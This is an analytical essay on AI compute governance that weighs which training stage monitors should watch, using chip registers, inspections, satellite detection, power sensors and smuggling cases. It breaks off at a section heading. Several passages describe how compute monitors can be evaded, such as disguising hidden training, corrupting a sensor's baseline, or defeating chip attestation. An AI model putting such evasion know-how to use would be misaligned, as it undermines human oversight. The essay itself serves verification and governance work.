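# Which Stage of AI Training Compute Monitoring Should Target

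## What compute monitoring is and the stages it can watch

"Compute" means computation and, by extension, the chips that perform it. Compute monitoring tracks the compute that goes into artificial intelligence (AI) models, so that somebody outside the developer knows who is building what. A monitor might count the AI chips that a company buys, ask a cloud provider which customers rent thousands of them at once, require a developer to report a large training run, or audit how a developer divides all its chips between research and serving customers.

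Compute attracts this attention because it is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. A few firms dominate the AI chip supply chain, and inspectors can count the chips. The most capable models also need a great deal of compute. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. But Sastry and colleagues treat the amount of training compute as only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

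### Who monitors, and why

A regulator usually wants transparency, which means learning that a powerful model is coming, and who is developing it, before the public does. According to Sastry and colleagues, before October 2023 only the companies knew the details of their largest training runs, and the United States government typically learned of a new model from its announcement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 then required developers to notify the government of training runs above a certain size, share the results of safety tests, and report the locations of their large chip clusters. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, but *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that size thresholds remain in European Union and Californian law.

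Cloud providers, the firms that rent out data centres, hold much of the same information. Most developers rent their compute, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market outside China. To bill its customers, a provider has to know how many chips each one is using and for how long. Know-your-customer rules make this information useful for monitoring by requiring providers to identify their large customers and tell the government who they are. Executive Order 14110 contained a rule of this kind for foreign customers. Such rules are less useful for monitoring companies such as Google and Meta, which own data centres and so act as their own provider.

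Monitoring chip makers matters most when the goal is to keep chips from a rival. The American export controls of October 2022 prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, with exceptions for consumer products such as gaming chips. To enforce such a ban, a government needs to know who buys a chip and where it ends up, but little about what runs on it.

After delivery, a chip's maker can see little of how it is used. Current AI chips keep no tamper-proof log of their use, and an operator with full control of the server can reset or forge the counters they do have. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes fitting chips with a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure, which could log each chip's work and add up the computation across many chips.

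States that agree to restrict AI would need a verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of such an agreement can depend on whether each state can tell that the others comply. One simple-sounding claim to check, from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is "This compute is only being used for inference and not training." This is hard to prove to a hostile government without showing it the model or the data. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a system that inspectors could add to existing data centres under an arms-control-like agreement, and presents it as a working draft for specialists to correct. Other proposals work entirely outside the chip, using taps on the network between chips, sensors that record power use, staff interviews, whistleblower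 programmes and national intelligence.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) says the technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy. He expects a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He describes himself as a non-expert and relied heavily on AI agents for the research.

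Companies, too, might accept a limit and need someone to check it. Much of the debate in late 2026 is about pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers keep to common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how they use their compute and third-party auditors to verify the reports, ideally with government support. The obvious way to cheat is to do the prohibited work on chips the auditors don't know about, so Lifland wants the auditors to verify the company's stock of chips too.

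### How a developer makes a model

In Pachocki's short description, a company builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then applies other techniques to draw out what the model can do. The experiments before a big run and the serving of customers after it bring the total to five steps.

A few firms design AI chips, fabricate them, and build the lithography machines that fabrication requires. Cloud companies and the largest developers buy the chips and install them in data centres, where fast networks join thousands of them into a cluster that works as a single system. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* (2026) explains that a large model often does not fit into the memory of one chip or even one server. The developer then has to spread it over many chips, which exchange data over these networks throughout the training run.

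Before committing a cluster to one large training run, researchers run smaller experiments to decide how many layers the network will have, which data to train on, and how many times to train on each piece of it. This work has no single start date and can continue while one model is in training and another is serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) classify experiments to improve algorithms and data as "capabilities" compute, along with generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these activities. They acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

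Pretraining produces the base model. The network starts with a very large set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It processes an enormous body of text and code in small pieces called tokens, predicting the next token at every position. The training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Researchers then measure how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. This measure is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

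A base model continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after that stage. In fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model towards higher scores. The grade can come from a program that checks the answer, or from a reward model, a separate network that developers train to supply feedback. Kaplan says RL teaches skills and behaviours such as solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless.

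Each attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning (RL) is called a rollout. Producing a rollout is inference, which means running the model to generate output, as happens when a customer uses it. Ord therefore separates inference during training from inference at deployment. This distinction has become more important since 2024, when Sastry and colleagues wrote that "enhancement" after pretraining typically needs much less compute than pretraining itself. In 2025, Ord cited a report that xAI had used roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4.

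The last stage is serving the model. Customers reach it through a chat window, an app, or their own software, and every reply requires inference. The developer also runs the model internally to evaluate it or write code. What people can do with a model at this stage depends partly on the software around it. A post by the research institute Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter gives the example of Claude Code, an Anthropic product that supplies a model with external tools and makes it a far more capable programmer without further training.

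The stages are less distinct in practice than this order suggests. Pachocki acknowledges that algorithmic progress can blur the boundary between training phases. The Information, a technology news site, reported that an Oracle chief executive asked OpenAI's Hoeschele how the company divides its compute between training models and running them. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," Hoeschele answered, explaining that models would ideally be running, sampling and training all the time. A company may also train on its earlier conversations with customers, which Dean and Larsen list as a separate entry.

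### How to measure a training run

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A training run has a total in FLOP, while a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. For pretraining, a rule of thumb connects the total to the size of the model and of its dataset:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4. Inference skips this backward pass, so generating a rollout or a reply to a customer takes only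 about 2 × N FLOP per token. The rule ignores some smaller terms, including the extra compute needed for very long inputs. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for those models N should include only the active parameters.

A model with one trillion parameters and about 16.7 trillion training tokens would thus take roughly 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that the developer has 30,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, and that each sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

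30,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

The example assumes that each chip sustains about 40% of its peak speed, because chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Nvidia advertises a peak of just under 10^15 FLOP per second for the H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At the assumed speed, the job takes about 69 million chip-hours. The developer could run it on 60,000 chips for 48 days or on 10,000 chips for more than nine months.

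The largest clusters of 2026 are much bigger than the one in the example. Hardwareluxx reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, both newer and faster than the H100. If each chip did only the work of an H100, and SpaceX could use them all for one run without losing efficiency, 10^26 FLOP would take a little over five days.

It is still a large run for a single model. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many of them far less. Chinese technology outlets reported the figure but disagreed about who gave it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) credits Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, while IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* credits Kaplan.

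Any such total also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training but leaves out ancillary work such as generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Executive Order 14110 also left this work out, while the EU's AI Act includes it. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", raises a similar problem. Counting only the student's training run misses the compute used to train the teacher and to generate the outputs the student imitates.

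### The choice of stage

Nobody has the staff to inspect all of this closely, and developers have reasons to resist. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring can leak sensitive commercial information, and that information companies disclose to a regulator may become a target for espionage. How much a monitor has to see varies a good deal from step to step. A monitor needs sales and shipping records to count chips, and at least the developer's name, the date and the size to register a large training run. The log that Dean and Larsen propose for all of a company's compute would record the owner, chip type, time, code and datasets of each research job, and full transcripts of much of the inference.

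Lawmakers have so far focused mainly on scale. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observes that their efforts largely rely on the assumption that bigger pretraining is the path to more advanced capabilities, while major companies are turning to other methods. If that assumption is wrong, monitors could be watching a stage that matters less than one they are not watching.

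Inspection effort and tolerance for intrusion are limited, so a monitor must choose which step to watch: chip acquisition, experiments, pretraining, post-training or serving. The choice depends on whether a developer can skip the step, whether an outsider can see it, and whether the warning comes early enough to act on.

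## Bottleneck, visibility and warning time

A step is a bottleneck for a capability if a developer can't reach that capability by skipping the step or replacing it cheaply. Some alternative nearly always exists, so it matters how much that alternative costs. Whether a step is a bottleneck also depends on the capability. A very large training run may be a bottleneck for a frontier general-purpose model, but not for predicting protein structure. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Sastry and colleagues estimate that this is about a hundredth of the compute used to train a model like GPT-4.

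Observability is how reliably an outsider can tell that a step is taking place, and how costly and intrusive it is to check. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, uses a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos are large, stationary and distinctive, so a rival can monitor them from outside. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who goes in to find out may also learn the plant's legitimate trade secrets. AI clusters fall between the two because the building is conspicuous, but the same chips can run both permitted and prohibited work.

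Warning time is the time between the detection of a step and the point when someone can use the resulting model. It has to be longer than the time the monitor needs to respond. If a regulator takes 60 days to test a model and reach a decision, 30 days of warning is too little. Nuclear inspectors use a similar measure called breakout time, the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The equivalent figures for AI are still uncertain. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list as open research questions how long an actor would need to produce its own chips, build a data centre or reach a particular level of capability.

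A step can have one of these properties and lack another. Training at a single large site is easy to see. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting storage and cooling. But developers can sometimes train without such a site. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant 72B, a model that about 20 separate participants pretrained together, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule gives roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 1/200 of 10^26, and Clark compares the result to models of 2023 or 2024. Covenant 72B shows that developers can avoid the large site for a model of that size, but not yet for a frontier one. Someone who downloads a model with public weights (its trained parameters) can avoid the large training run altogether.

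A company at the frontier could hardly give up research experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most of such a company's spending on research computing goes to work other than the final training run. But experiments are hard for an outsider to spot, because there is no single large event to look for and they can share a cluster with the company's other work.

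A public launch is visible to everyone but gives no advance warning. The developer may already have been using the model internally for months, and Sastry and colleagues argue that internal use can itself carry severe risks.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case for monitoring compute. They give four properties of compute that make monitoring it feasible, and these properties are relevant to different parts of the problem.

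| Property | What Sastry and colleagues mean by it | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips, large buildings and a great deal of power | Visibility |
| Quantifiability | Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections | Visibility |
| Excludability | Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it | Acting on a warning |
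| Supply-chain concentration | Very few firms carry out the key steps of chip production | The bottleneck in obtaining chips |

Concentration comes closest to the definition of a bottleneck. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors used for AI. The Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer cannot easily find another supplier. Concentration also improves visibility, because a monitor has only a few sellers to question.

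Excludability matters once a warning has arrived. A chip that one company is using is unavailable to another, and the chip's owner can cut off a customer's access.

None of the four properties shows that a developer needs much compute. Sastry and colleagues argue for that separately, using scaling laws, which describe the regular relationship between a model's performance and the compute, data and parameters that go into it. The four properties belong to chips in general, so they give no reason to monitor one stage of training over another. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are on it. A monitor needs the owner's reports or some way to examine the work itself to learn that. Their case is therefore strong for monitoring chips and large facilities, but it does not establish which activities inside a facility a monitor should watch.

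### The argument for covering the bottleneck

Put as a series of steps, the argument runs:

1. Developers who want to avoid scrutiny will change their route to avoid a monitored step.
2. If they can reach the same capability without that step, watching it gives no assurance, however visible it is.
3. Monitoring effort therefore belongs where the routes converge.

There is good evidence that people look for other ways to get computing power when one is restricted. Sastry and colleagues describe how, after the United States restricted chip exports to China, buyers tried smuggling chips, buying chips that the rules did not cover, and renting computing in the cloud. Hidden chips, which worry Lifland, would similarly let a company get around a pacing agreement. But many developers would rather file a form than redesign a training run to avoid monitoring.

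For this reason, "no assurance" is too strong. It is right about a determined developer who has a cheap way to avoid the monitored step. But the monitor still learns about everyone who doesn't bother to avoid it, and if avoiding it is expensive, the expense may slow down or deter the rest.

Even if routes converge on one step, the monitor might be unable to detect it, or might detect it only when the model is nearly finished. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the monitor can detect the step often enough and early enough for coverage to be worthwhile. How often is enough depends on the alternatives, as a small calculation illustrates.

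### An invented example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that developers can reach some dangerous capability by many routes, and that a monitor has the staff to watch only one step. The monitor detects step A 95% of the time when a developer takes it, but A lies on only 40% of the routes. Step B is harder to see, with a detection rate of 60%, but it lies on 95% of the routes. If a developer is equally likely to take any route, the chance of a useful warning is:

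detection × coverage × timeliness

Timeliness is the share of detections that come early enough to act on. If every detection does, the results are:

Step A: 0.95 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.38

Step B: 0.60 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.57

B is the better choice by a wide margin, and would remain so until its detection rate fell to 40%. Now suppose that half of B's warnings come too late:

Step B: 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.285

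This reverses the ranking. B ranks above A only if its warning comes in time in more than two-thirds of the cases the monitor detects. A modest delay can cancel the large advantage of monitoring an unavoidable stage.

So far we have assumed that the developer chooses a route without considering the monitor. But laws and treaties are usually public, so a developer can read them before choosing. The difficulty of the easiest detour then matters much more than the share of routes that include the monitored step. If detours took no extra effort, neither step would be worth monitoring, because the developer would avoid A by taking one of the other 60% of routes, or B by taking one of the remaining 5%.

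Suppose that avoiding A adds 5% to the cost of a project, while avoiding B doubles it. A developer willing to pay up to 50% extra for secrecy will avoid A but not B, so the value of monitoring A falls from 0.38 to zero. Even with half the warnings late, a monitor at B has a 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 chance of getting a warning in time, so B is again the better stage to monitor.

In practice some developers would adapt and others wouldn't. If s is the share who adapt, the two steps are equally valuable when:

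0.38 × (1 − s) = 0.285 × (1 − s) + 0.30 × s

This gives a threshold of s ≈ 0.24. The monitor should watch A if s is below it and B if s is above it. Two monitors who agree on every technical fact could still choose differently if one expects mostly honest companies and the other expects cheating.

### The 1963 test ban

The nuclear powers faced a similar choice when they tried to ban weapons tests. A state could test in the atmosphere, underwater, in outer space or underground, and underground tests were the hardest to distinguish from natural events.

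According to the history of the negotiations in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, experts from both blocs proposed a network in 1958 of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships, along with aircraft flights. They accepted that inspectors would still have to visit some sites to find out whether a tremor came from an earthquake or an explosion. New American test data then showed that the two were harder to tell apart than the experts had believed. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States eventually lowered its demand to seven. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, made harder by the chance that inspectors would spy.

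Neither side moved further. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 34 American senators proposed a resolution in May 1963 urging a partial ban. In July Premier Khrushchev called for a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where both sides agreed they could police it with their existing systems. The negotiators finished the text within ten days, after eight years of argument.

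Testing continued underground. The yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 568 American and Soviet tests by the end of 1963 and 1,177 afterwards, or about 30 a year from 1945 to 1963 and about 41 a year from then until the last American test in 1992. The National Security Archive (2013) documents that some of the underground explosions released radioactive material that crossed borders. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race".

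As a restraint on weapons development, the treaty fits the bottleneck argument well. It banned the kinds of tests that negotiators knew they could detect, and the superpowers moved their testing underground. But the treaty was also meant to reduce radioactive fallout, which had caused much of the public pressure for a ban, and it did. Rhodes also credits it with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, because it made testing much more expensive. The superpowers could afford underground tests more easily than a newcomer could. And with the talks deadlocked over inspections, the realistic alternative in 1963 was probably no treaty, rather than a complete ban.

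Verification did improve, and the United Nations now describes underground tests as usually evident from seismic activity. But it took another 33 years to reach a treaty that prohibited underground explosions too. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 did so and set up an international monitoring system, but it had still not entered into force when the Arms Control Association reviewed its figures in October 2025.

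### Objections and replies

A bottleneck is useful to an inspector only if it is visible. In the example, a detection rate of zero makes the product zero, whatever the coverage. The usual reply is that engineers can make a step more visible, and some recent evidence supports this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a sensor that loops around a wire, to measure the current a GPU draws. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, and fitted a model only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, so that anything else would stand out. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When he alternated hidden training with declared inference, the system detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

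This system is far from ready for use in inspections. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 chips each produced false alarms that often, a monitor would receive more than 1,100 an hour unless it could combine the signals. The method also depends on an honest sample of permitted work. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is recording the sample, the system can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up the development of verification technology. The objection is correct today for the least visible steps, and answering it depends on further research.

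Better sensors could also make an agreement harder to reach. A War on the Rocks article notes that the analysis used to detect a prohibited training run can also extract secrets, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments, from harmless-looking compliance data. States may then refuse the access that the sensors need. The article calls for "filterability", a design that separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected side check what the monitor collected. It says that whether anyone could achieve this against a hostile state is conjecture.

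Bottlenecks also move between stages, which is a more awkward difficulty. OpenAI has published a chart of how well its base models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining improved again. This is one company's chart, and he acknowledges possible problems with the measurement. If he is right, though, a monitor who chose to target pretraining in 2023 would have missed most of the next few years' progress, and one who dropped it in late 2025 would have done so just before it started improving again.

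Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the details of compute rules at least once a year. That may be too slow if AI accelerates its own development as soon as 2027, as Pachocki has warned it could (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Another option is to monitor something that pretraining and post-training share, such as the chips they need or the company that runs them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large AI developers as businesses, partly because rules that depend on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date. This approach makes the choice of stage less urgent, but it gives the monitor more to examine and misses developers the regulator doesn't know about.

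Even chips become a weaker bottleneck over time for any fixed capability. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips needed to match last year's model, while the most capable new model may need more compute than ever. A monitor has to decide whether it is concerned with the first developer to reach a capability or with later ones.

The remaining objection is that visible steps cost little to monitor. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends rules based on training compute as a first filter. Frontier language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so a regulator could set a threshold just above existing models, test whatever crossed it for dangerous capabilities, and raise the threshold if it found none. It argues that without such a filter, regulation would burden start-ups for little reduction in risk. The cost argument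 still holds, but the article dates from the time of GPT-4, before the shift to post-training that thezvi describes, so the correlation it relies on is now less certain.

It is a good reason to watch the cheap step as well as the bottleneck. In the invented example, watching both would raise the chance of a warning from 0.57 to between 0.72 and 0.75, depending on how the routes overlap. This assumes that every warning comes in time, no developer adapts, and the two detections are independent. It is dangerous to rely on the cheap step alone and assume that no warning means compliance. A monitor who watched only A would miss 62% of the projects, even if nobody were trying to hide.

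## Chip acquisition

Experiments, pretraining, post-training and serving customers all use the same kinds of chips, so a monitor who tracks chips doesn't have to guess which stage will matter most next year. However, tracking chips gives coarser information. A list of chip owners shows who could train a large model, and roughly how large it could be, but not who is training one.

### From the factory to the data centre

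To make an AI chip, a factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer, cuts the wafer into separate processors, and packages each processor with its memory. Few firms can do any of this for the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks, in addition to ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's factories. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. No other firm matches TSMC's scale in advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Groq's processors hold their working memory on the chip itself, so a monitor who tracked only sales of high-bandwidth memory would miss them.

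This concentration makes a register of owners possible. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "chip directory" run by a consortium of governments, because no single country controls the whole supply chain. Inspectors would first count output at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the level that efficient training chips need. The consortium would then verify each transfer, from factory to packaging plant to buyer. If wafers or chips went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would record its unique number and the owner's name, and the owner would have to report any resale or damage.

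Owners can lie about resales, so Shavit also proposes random inspections. An inspector names particular chips from the directory and asks to see them, in the data centre or at a neutral site. Manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip. If the number matches, the owner still has that chip.

The inspector need not look at every chip. If a share f of a company's registered chips is missing and the inspector picks s of them at random from a large stock, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is about:

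1 − (1 − f)^s

If a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them, an inspector who asks to see 230 chosen at random has a 90% chance of detecting the sale. For the same chance, the inspector needs to request only 22 chips if the company has sold 10,000, but about 2,300 if it has sold 100. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking a large owner for large diversions takes little of an inspector's time. The calculation assumes that the owner can't present a substitute chip with a forged identifying number, so Shavit wants chip designers to make the number impossible to alter.

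Between inspections, software can check where a chip is. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives one millisecond after the message was sent, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. A chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, could reply to a server in neighbouring Singapore about that quickly. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer.

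Nvidia already sells chips with part of this system. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as an open-source program that runs on a customer's servers and sends operating data to an Nvidia cloud service. On the two newest chip generations, it also uses cryptographic attestation, in which the hardware proves its identity with a secret key. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system estimates location from the servers' data and the delay in their communications. Shavit warns that somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip, such as its owner, can defeat its attestation, although the attack would usually leave damage that an inspector could find.

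### The chips already sold

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, so that a chip with twice the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. By this measure, Epoch AI's data put the world stock at over 15 million in January 2026. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten used an Epoch total of 20.2 million "chips", but they compared it with clusters measured in H100-equivalents. If the total is also in H100-equivalents, the number of physical chips is smaller.

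Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, or 78%, to a named company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. However, Epoch has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is high because a million H100-equivalents in one cluster, at the 40% efficiency of the earlier example, would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. More likely, though, many owners hold these chips in small lots.

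Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers new chip production "considerably easier" to track than chips that companies have already sold and distributed, because a few factories make nearly all new chips. Older chips may have changed hands several times, and smuggled ones may have no formal records. Barnett adds two problems that sales records cannot solve. A government that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and it may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military data centres.

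Time would only partly reduce the problem of unregistered chips. If the world stock doubled every year and a register started today, unregistered chips would make up an eighth of the total after three years. Shavit expects older chips to matter less as hardware improves, which is reasonable if the monitor cares about the most capable model in the world. But the number of unregistered chips would not change, except as some wore out, and better algorithms would let each one do more. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that needs 30,000 chips for 96 days now would need only about 3,300 for the same period in two years.

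### Finding a hidden data centre

If a cluster is missing from the register, someone has to find the building that houses it. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how large a site must be for outsiders to distinguish it from neighbouring buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
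| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellites can identify a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling towers. The cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them is unusual. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

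The threshold of 10,000 comes largely from one test, in which an image classifier by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Better chips make detection harder, because they fit the same computing power into a smaller building that uses less electricity.

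The range of 335 to 1,325 large data centres is the 70% confidence interval of a 2023 estimate. It covers data centres of every kind and is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Even if there were several thousand, an inspectorate could check them all. Electricity records would help to find missing sites, but a steady load of 10 megawatts might also be a smelter, a university campus or a cryptocurrency mine. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as AI training.

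All of this assumes that nobody is hiding clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go undetected if deliberately concealed, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. Some proposed treaties would require detecting much smaller clusters. One of the eight proposals they compare would require monitoring clusters of 16 H100s or more, about 1/600 of the size at which satellites become reliable. For clusters that small, a treaty would depend on declarations, sales records and informants.

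### Smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since August 2022. The black market that followed is the best available evidence of how reliable chip records are when people try to evade them.

The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that investigators in Texas broke up a smuggling ring in 2025 that had allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on shipments with the name of a fake company. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, a case that ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) links to the server maker Super Micro. Taiwanese prosecutors accuse nine people over 74 servers that allegedly reached China and another 56 that the coast guard seized in May, according to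 NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a Californian company owner for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million.

If a server holds eight chips and costs roughly $300,000, the Californian case would involve about 8,000 chips. A cluster of that many chips in one building would be close to the size that is recognisable in satellite images. The 74 Taiwanese servers would hold about 600 chips, far too few to notice in such images.

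The totals are much less certain. The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement quoted in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House committee concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to build its model. Many of these claims are still allegations, and court cases include only the smugglers who were caught, so nobody can work out the full volume from them.

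The Californian and Taiwanese cases do support the narrower conclusion that a seller's records are reliable as far as the first buyer and can fail after that, because much of the alleged fraud was in the paperwork. By contrast, congressional records show that American firms received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, legally to Chinese buyers. That is far more than the quantities in the two cases, and a register could record all of these chips from the licences.

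The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, gives some idea of how quickly a government reacts. The US Commerce Department's monitoring flagged suspicious activity in 2024. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June. Prosecutors were still gathering information from Nvidia, as a witness, at the start of December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. The joint statement announces no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

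### Chip-location law in the United States

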